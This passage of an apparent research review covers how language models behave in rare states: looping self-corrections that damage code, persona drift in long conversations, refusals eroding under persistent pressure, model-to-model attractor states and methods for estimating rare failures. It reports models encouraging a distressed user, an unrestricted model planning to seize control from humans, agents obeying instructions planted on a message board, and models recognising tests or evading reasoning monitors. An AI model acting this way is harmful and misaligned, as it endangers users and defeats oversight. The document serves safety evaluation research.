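|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
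| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one bug | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

If the rates in the first row applied in every round, only about 52% of programs that started correct would still work after two rounds. In the long run, the share of working programs would approach

repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate) = 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293) ≈ 17%

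This is only a rough guide, because the actual rates varied between programs and many runs settled into a fixed state. It still shows why repeated checking can make good code worse when a model finds imaginary bugs more easily than it fixes real ones. Rewriting the whole file was safer, and Gemini repaired faulty programs slightly more often than it damaged them when it did this.

Many runs ended in a cycle. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation to fix a supposed error, then put it back in the next round to fix another, with a confident explanation each time. Some cycles alternated indefinitely between a working program and a broken one. Every response in such a cycle can look sensible when read alone, unlike in loops where a model repeats the same words.

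These claims about bugs were false, but they do not appear to have been dishonest, because they matched Qwen's internal verdict. Wang-Lin and colleagues compared the model's internal states for programs it confidently judged faulty with those for programs it confidently judged correct, and found a direction that tracked the verdict. Weakening the model's activity along this direction stopped the edits, so every working program stayed intact but the faulty ones went unrepaired. Strengthening it led to slightly more rounds of editing, and the model began trying to replace code that was not in the file. The direction seems to control how readily the model judges code faulty, rather than how well it finds bugs.

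In each round, the model saw only the current program, with no record of its earlier edits, and most programs had about 40 lines. The damage therefore accumulated without a long context or a single long output. The model lacked a reliable signal that it had finished, which a set of tests could have supplied. Both models are small and well behind current ones, so the rates should not be applied to today's coding agents. However, Wang-Lin and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues in which most models made a critical mistake during long tasks and never recovered.

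### Separating length from difficulty

A study from Anthropic's fellows program tried to separate the effects of length and difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or unpredictably as they reason for longer. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

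Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance.

Incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many, so a high value does not mean that the model is bad. In the squared-error version, incoherence on a question with two options equals the share of attempts the model gets right. A model that is always wrong scores 0, and one that is right nine times in ten scores 0.9.

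The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, and the models answered them less accurately, so this result alone cannot show that length caused the incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question by dividing each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. For example, a model might be wrong 40% of the time in both groups but choose the same wrong option in the short attempts and several different ones in the long attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in coding tasks when they divided the attempts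 by number of actions.

This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question but not for trouble during a particular attempt. A model that starts badly may reason for longer as a result, which would make the length a symptom of the trouble. Another experiment supports this interpretation. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length caused most of the incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. The researchers suggest that larger budgets may help because they give models more chances to backtrack and correct errors.

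Length did have an effect in a simpler setting. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimizes a mathematical function step by step, then fed the networks their own predictions. Although the function stayed the same, variance made up a growing share of the error as the steps accumulated. That share leveled off in smaller networks. Each step started from the result of the previous one, and nothing corrected a bad step.

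One way to correct errors is to average several attempts. On science questions, averaging o4-mini's answers over E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E of the original and left the bias unchanged. An agent often cannot use this method because it may be unable to undo an action, such as sending a message, before trying again.

The safety questions give only indirect evidence about trained behavior. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, and answers to open-ended questions varied more when the models reasoned for longer. But the researchers measured this variation by comparing numerical representations of the texts, which also reflect subject and wording, so more variation does not necessarily mean less safe answers, though it does make a single test run a poor guide to what a model will do next time.

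Difficulty therefore explains more of the decline than length does, at least where researchers have tried to separate the two. Length matters mainly when each step depends on earlier ones and the model has no reliable way to notice or reverse a mistake. The closest comparison for refusals also suggests that length is not the main cause, since Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b answered the same harmful requests more safely when it used more reasoning effort.

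## Drift in long conversations and when models talk to each other

In a conversation, unlike in a long answer, another speaker writes part of the text from which the model predicts. A user can gradually shift the conversation until it no longer resembles the short, orderly exchanges of safety training. Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from its trained assistant character during such a conversation.

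### Finding the assistant's character inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this drift in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates the model's normal character from others it can play:

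1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per character.
2. A judge model rated how fully each response took on the character, and the researchers discarded responses that did not. They averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for each character.
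3. They averaged the activations of 1,200 ordinary responses to the same questions in the same way.
4. They subtracted one average from the other:

   Assistant Axis = average as the Assistant − average across fully played characters

A response's position on this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its normal one.

The researchers also searched for the directions along which the character vectors varied most, without specifying which end was the Assistant. The top direction was very similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other, near the default Assistant. This direction largely matched the Assistant Axis, so a model's characters seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

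Changing the activations also affected the models' behavior. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it claimed to be a human developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

Much of this structure exists before chat training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's responses through Gemma's base model, they found nearly the same main directions. Pushing two base models toward the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. Chat training therefore seems to build the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned.

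### Why therapy drifts and coding does not

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. Another model played the user, working from a short backstory and a topic. The researchers ran 100 conversations on each subject and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

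All three chat models stayed close to their normal character in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Requests for things like a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept a model in character. It moved away when users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience. A request for a checklist looks much like an ordinary training example, but a model has to invent a speaker with feelings to describe what running out of tokens feels like.

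The latest user message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. If so, drift continues mainly because the user keeps sending similar messages. However, the analysis did not include the model's previous position as a predictor, so it cannot rule out a separate effect of earlier turns.

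One example shows that a model that has drifted can return to the Assistant range. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it began answering unethical questions. After they asked some ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, its activations moved back into that range. It refused the next harmful question, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

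### How drift relates to harmful replies

To test whether drift makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 characters with ten unrelated questions. They followed each opening turn with one of 440 harmful questions, repeating this for every question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation, which is the square of those correlations.

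First replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. When first replies were far from that end, the likelihood of harmful answers depended heavily on the character. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Distance therefore shows that a model has left its usual character but not which character has replaced it. A prompt assigned these models their characters, so the correlations do not show how often gradual drift leads to harm.

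The evidence for gradual drift is a few detailed examples. In one, Llama first told a distressed simulated user that its goal was to provide assistance, but later claimed a special relationship with the user and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about their beliefs that they were not losing touch with reality. Neither user asked for anything that a standard refusal test would contain. The models failed by encouraging the users and missing signs of danger.

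### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which stops a model's position on the axis from falling below a set minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the minimum position along the axis. If τ is 5 and the activation's position is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the position to 5. If the position is already 7, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

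They set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, which the models wrote as themselves and in character. This was close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses, so some of those must fall below τ, and capping also alters some normal text. Capping worked best across several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third of them would still produce harmful answers.

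The result may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same tests. The tests also left out fiction and role-play, where pulling the model toward the Assistant seems most likely to reduce quality. When the researchers replayed the examples of gradual drift with capping, the models suggested that users seek support from other people, and Llama recognized the suicidal user's distress. They replayed only a few conversations, so this doesn't show how often capping helps. The three models are also well behind current ones, and none reasons at length before answering.

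### When a user keeps asking

Drift can also happen when a user openly pursues a harmful goal. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with one request for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

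The researchers first built branching conversations. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, the model's sixth reply. Each tree held 2,048 (2¹¹) complete conversations, and they built ten trees for each model and request. To reach depth 101, the model's 51st reply, they used 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request, because a tree doubles in size with every message. The table shows the share of safe replies.

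| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one Llama tree for the medical request, for example, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% at depth 11. Most of the decline came early, beginning around the second reply.

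The branching trees contain less independent evidence than their size implies. Each tree has 2,048 endings but only two first replies, so ten trees contain only 20 first replies. Half of a tree's endings descend from each first reply, so a single early concession could affect about a thousand endings. Still, the decline was large for every model and request, and it continued in the separate unbranched conversations.

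As the long conversations went on, the classifier generally rated more of the user's messages safe, but the model's replies kept getting less safe, so increasingly explicit requests can't explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely. They caution that their results do not show that accumulated context is the only cause, because a user can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly through messages that look harmless. The number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's unsafe replies also increased together, so their effects are hard to separate.

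This seems to conflict with the finding that the latest message largely determines a model's position on the Assistant Axis. But a follow-up such as "What comes next?" is harmless by itself and dangerous after half a set of instructions, and a model could answer it while remaining in its usual character. The content of a history also seems to matter more than its length, since Sun, Liu and Weng found that agents acted more safely after a series of ordinary tasks.

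### What OpenAI has reported

Companies can observe long conversations with real users, which researchers mostly have to simulate. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline at first, then giving an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

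Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in new, difficult long conversations. OpenAI described its tests for GPT-5.1 as typically very long, with bad replies from earlier models in the conversation history. Such tests measure whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. Researchers run a similar test when they write the opening of a harmful answer for a model and check whether it still refuses.

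A fixed history cannot show how a user would react to the new model's replies. In February 2026, OpenAI announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, with a simulated user who responds to what the model writes. That July, it published results for several generations of models. The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's safety policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
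|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models were not always safer. The share of unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these rates do not describe typical use. They are also averages over every reply in a conversation, so they don't show whether safety declines as a conversation gets longer.

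OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses long conversations more directly. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. For this update, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier signs of danger when interpreting a later request. OpenAI also added short safety notes that can carry those signs into a new conversation.

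### Where models end up when they talk to each other

When a model replaces the human user, the conversation has no human who would normally change the subject or leave. Such conversations often settle into a recognizable pattern of text, called an attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the text moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

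Conversations between copies of other models end differently. In informal experiments in 2026, researchers invited two copies of a model to discuss anything and let them talk for 30 turns. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and keep refining them, while Grok's text became nearly nonsensical. Even when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the two copies ended up repeating the same sentence about how gyms grade their routes.

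Instructions did not reliably prevent this. One prompt banned GPT-5.2 from designing systems, protocols or decision trees, but by turn 22 the model had produced a branching decision procedure. Combining the ban with the climbing topic worked better, and three such conversations stayed on climbing, although they became very technical. In another test, one copy of Grok played a bored office worker asking about spreadsheets. The conversation still turned into excited, emoji-filled chatter about football and video games, so the cause isn't only that both speakers are acting as assistants.

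Ko and Geiping ran a more controlled experiment in which two copies of the same model argued opposite sides in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. Replies from different models started out similar, then moved apart toward regions characteristic of each model.

To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping compared the distance between two models' final replies with the spread of one model's own. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But their formula works out to

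score = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

where W_A and W_B are the average squared distances of each model's final replies from their own center, and D is the distance between the two centers. This can never be less than 1. Two models whose final replies had the same center and spread would score 2, so a score above 1 says nothing about separation.

Other results support their conclusion better. The regions remained when both copies were neutral discussants, and selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them. A judge model also found differences in style. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself much more than the other models did.

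A partner can change how a model's conversations end. Ko and Geiping also paired different models and measured how far each moved toward its partner's usual ending, where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete shift. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku moved 0.27. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation.

One proposed explanation is that two copies amplify each other's small biases, so each reply is slightly more intense than the last. This could explain escalating gratitude, but it does not fit opinions well. When Ko and Geiping did not assign sides, copies of a model settled at a stable position on each topic instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

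### Do models fall back to their base model?

Another theory is that a long conversation between models is so far off-distribution that they return to base-model behavior. This would be an example of the strong claim that safety training covers only typical trajectories. OLMo 3's developers publish checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in training, which makes it possible to test the theory. The table shows how 30-turn conversations between two copies of the same checkpoint developed, with five runs for each of several checkpoints.

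| Training stage | Typical conversation |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Assistant phrases and safety-policy points, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | The same paragraphs repeated word for word in every run |
| Preference training | Varied material, including coding tutorials and fantasy fiction |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Detailed discussions of physics, gene editing and deep-sea animals |
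| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Sparse, meditative phrases in four of the five runs |

The endings changed as training continued, even though the training stages share a base model. If the models were simply returning to that base, the endings should have been much the same. The earliest loops also consisted of offers of help and safety policies, which a base model would be unlikely to write in an open-ended conversation. This suggests that training after the base model shapes the endings. It fits a rival explanation that Ko and Geiping describe, in which a model without a human partner settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

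The base model may still contribute. GPT-2 looped without any chat training, so looping does not require it. The meditative phrases in late OLMo checkpoints resemble the mystical prose that Lu and colleagues produced by pushing Llama and Gemma away from the Assistant. The OLMo conversations may therefore have drifted toward characters learned from web text. However, the OLMo experiment did not measure the models' activations and relied on reading a few transcripts, and the finished OLMo models had no single characteristic ending.

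### Strange endings and unsafe ones

An odd end state is not in itself a safety failure. Two models that exchange leaf symbols for ten turns waste computing time but do not hurt anyone. This can happen whether or not a model still refuses harmful requests.

An experiment with Gemma 4 31B compared the original model with a version altered to remove its refusals, using conversations of up to 50 turns between two copies. After an open invitation to discuss anything, both versions tended to end in the same kind of blissful farewell, so the farewell didn't indicate which version would refuse. When the opening prompt instead invited them to scheme, deceive or harm, the original quickly raised safety concerns, while the altered version planned how to take control from humans. Most of a safety classifier's warnings came from that prompt.

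Conversations between models become more dangerous when one can persuade the other to act. OpenAI tested this by giving agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed instructions posted there in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in normal use.

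## How to test behavior in rare states

None of the experiments on loops or repeated words tested refusals while the model was in the rare state. Such a test is not technically difficult, but it needs careful controls because a safe model, a broken model and an unsafe model behind a good filter can all get the same score.

### A test in five steps

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a reasoning model still refuses harmful requests once it has fallen into a loop.

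1. The developer chooses the state and writes down, before running anything, what counts as being in it. For loops, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the score

   repetition = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

   where Dₙ is the share of a response's n-token sequences that are distinct. They count a score of at least 0.99 as degenerate.
2. The developer brings the model into the state, preferably by collecting loops that it falls into by itself at the settings its users have. Pasting in another model's text is cheaper but less reliable, because text that traps one model may not trap another, as Pipis and colleagues found.
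3. Software checks every run against the criterion. The developer drops the runs that miss it and reports how many there were.
4. The developer poses harmful requests, along with harmless ones of similar subject and difficulty.
5. The developer poses the same requests in a fresh context, and again after ordinary text as long as the loop. The ordinary text shows how much of any change comes from length alone.

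A threshold of 0.99 is less strict than it sounds. If the three shares are equal, each only has to fall to about 22%, so a text that repeats every sentence five times would meet the threshold. A developer interested in endless loops should also require a minimum length.

The harmless requests make it possible to tell lost safety from lost ability, as in the filler experiments of Hadeliya and colleagues. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 60% and correct answers to harmless ones fall from 90% to 15%, the model has mostly broken down. If correct answers stay near 90%, the same drop in refusals would point to lost safety instead.

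The developer should also place requests both before and after the loop, because a long repetition can weaken the influence of the text before it.

### Recovery and honesty

A model tested while it is stuck in a loop will give little help with harmful requests, because it usually can't help with anything in that state. Recovery therefore needs a separate test that poses harmful requests right after the loop ends and again after several ordinary turns.

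A model can recover in one respect but not another. In the example from Lu and colleagues, Qwen's internal state returned to its usual range, but its refusals did not fully recover.

Honesty is harder to score than refusal, because a false statement can look like a true one. The evaluator should use questions with known answers, and only those the model answers correctly every time in a fresh context. A wrong answer in the rare state then can't be due to missing knowledge. It may still come from confusion, so the evaluator should record whether the model admitted uncertainty or stated the wrong answer confidently. Questions about invented people help with this, because the only honest reply is that the model does not know.

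Evaluators can also set up the situation the model has to report on, so that they know what an honest report should mention. For example, OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra deceives users include one with a broken search tool.

### When the score measures something else

A judge that checks for refusal phrases will label gibberish as compliance, while one that checks for useful instructions may label it as safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* when they test for flattery and invented facts. Their judge scores coherence and the unwanted trait separately, from 0 to 100, and they count a response as a failure only if both scores are at least 50.

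In tests of refusal, the judge should at least distinguish refusals, harmful help, harmless help and nonsense. A simple check is to run it on human-labeled examples of each, including some from the rare state, since a judge that works well on clean answers may not work on these.

Filters cause a different error by hiding how the model itself behaves. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested the model with different safeguards switched on. One benchmark asked for help evading the screening of DNA orders. Every configuration with the full production safeguards refused 100% of these requests, but an early variant without the separate biology classifiers refused only 2.1%, so the perfect score reflected the filter rather than the model.

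After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. An evaluator with only public access would have seen a 100% refusal rate both before and after the fix. The early variant also sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which a judge with only two labels would classify poorly.

Filters can also change which prompts reach the model. In experiments by Eshra and colleagues, the provider's filter blocked 73% of the prompts meant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the prompts were nearly random strings of tokens. With GPT-5.4, nearly every response that reached the length limit had used all its tokens on hidden reasoning, leaving no visible text to judge. Evaluators should count blocked prompts and empty responses separately, and should not count either as a refusal by the model.

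### When the model recognizes a test

A page of repeated fragments followed by a question about weapons looks suspicious. A capable model may infer that it is being tested and refuse more readily than it would with a real user, so the test would overstate its safety.

Models have recognized tests for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted and discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of it in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, that model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

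Those two findings make it less reliable to use a common remedy, which is to set aside the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test and see whether the rest give the same result. The model may also suspect a test in the remaining runs without writing so. In a September 2026 update to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness.

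Loops and drifting conversations taken from real use, with private details removed, look less staged than ones a researcher assembles. The evaluator can also compare how often the model mentions being tested in the rare state and in the fresh context. If it does so in 40% of rare-state runs and 5% of fresh-context runs, a higher refusal rate in the rare state is weak evidence of how the model would treat a real user.

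### How many runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model has no failures in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A model that failed at that rate would pass the test one time in 20 and fail about 1,000 times in a million such episodes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

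The runs also have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 samples for each of 30 requests. If each request either always fails or never fails, the developer has tested only 30 cases, and the bound for new requests is about 9.5%. Different requests and different routes into the state are therefore more useful than repeated samples.

Judge errors loosen the bound further. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. False alarms are easier to deal with, because someone can read the few responses that the judge flags.

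Comparing the rare state with the fresh context can be informative even when failures are few. Suppose the model fails five times in 3,000 runs in the rare state and never in 3,000 fresh ones. If the state made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either group, and all five would occur in the rare state only about 3% of the time.

### The chance of entering the state

The 0.1% bound applies only to episodes in which the model is already in the state. The overall risk also depends on how often it gets there:

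P(failure) = P(model enters the state) × P(failure, given the state)

If the model enters the state in one conversation out of 10,000, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in ten million. At that rate, there could be up to 100 failures in a billion conversations. Establishing the same bound from ordinary conversations would take about 30 million without a failure, far more than testing inside the state requires.

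This example assumes that every conversation in the state contains a harmful request, as in the test. If only one in 100 does, the bound falls to one failure in a billion conversations. The example also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether it enters the state naturally or a researcher puts it there.

Eshra and colleagues measure only the chance of entering a state. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens, using the token embeddings of a small second model. For very long responses, it works as follows:

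1. It runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the longest responses.
2. It makes small changes to these prompts, accepting only new ones whose responses are at least as long as the shortest it kept, until it again has 1,000.
3. It repeats this until at least 10% of the responses reach 20,000 tokens.
4. It multiplies the shares together.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated rate of reaching the limit was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have found only about one that reached the limit. With the same source of prompts, the rate was 0.4% for Qwen3-14B, 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

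These rates are useful for comparing models, but they can't serve as the first factor in the product above. Deriving the prompts from a different second model changed some estimates by up to 100-fold, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimating how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Few users type 40 nearly random tokens, so a developer would do better to count loops in records of real use.

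### Extrapolating from the riskiest samples

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from less extreme cases. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query can have a probability of one in a million and still be informative, even though the behavior would almost never appear in a normal test. The method has four steps:

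1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of several hundred queries.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest query among n.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 10,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Extending the line gives 10⁻² for the riskiest of a million. No test query would have failed in practice, yet someone who repeated the riskiest of the million queries would get a failure about once in 100 attempts.

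The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries lie far enough into the tail for the line to hold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line but does not guarantee it.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models, using queries for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to about a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

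Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled real responses, forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with a much better measure. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled responses from that, and corrected for the difference:

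estimate = average of h(x) × P(x, original) / P(x, unsafe version)

Here h is 1 if the judge labels response x harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the original model counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

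They also sampled the original models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries under greedy decoding, but it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples to 74.0% of the queries. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Judge errors could inflate these results. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would put 63% of queries on the list even if the model never failed. The low figure for OLMo suggests the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on OLMo's responses, but they may still account for some of the 74.0%.

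Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low rate for another, and the same probably applies to slightly different loops.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that its risk scores fit the forecasting line better. The method applies each adjustment only if it would also lower the risk on that task, so training cannot improve the fit by making the model more dangerous.

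### Estimating rare outputs from model internals

Importance sampling still has to find some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate a failure's probability without finding one. They asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction across random inputs. Their main method that uses the model's internals works as follows:

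1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its internal state just before it computes the logits.
2. Split each state into a component along a direction that favors the chosen token and a remainder.
3. Combine every component with every remainder, which gives n² artificial states.
4. Report the share of artificial states in which the chosen token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. The method assumes that the component and the remainder vary independently, but the split only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

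Wu and Hilton tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, using tokens whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. They still think it is promising, because estimating the probability of a failure can be easy even when searching for one is hopeless. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output of a secure hash function, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the output as random.

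Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reexamined the comparison. The original had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The internals-based method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

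Their own method also works on internal states, but it moves toward the failure in stages, much as RareTrap does with prompts. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token. Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. For a catastrophic failure, overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it. The older internals-based method did better under this rule because it tends to overestimate. When both errors were penalized about equally, the new method usually did better.

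Both papers study single tokens and models with at most four layers. Their methods cannot yet estimate how often a full-sized chat model abandons a refusal, which takes many tokens and a judge to recognize.

### What automated audits can cover

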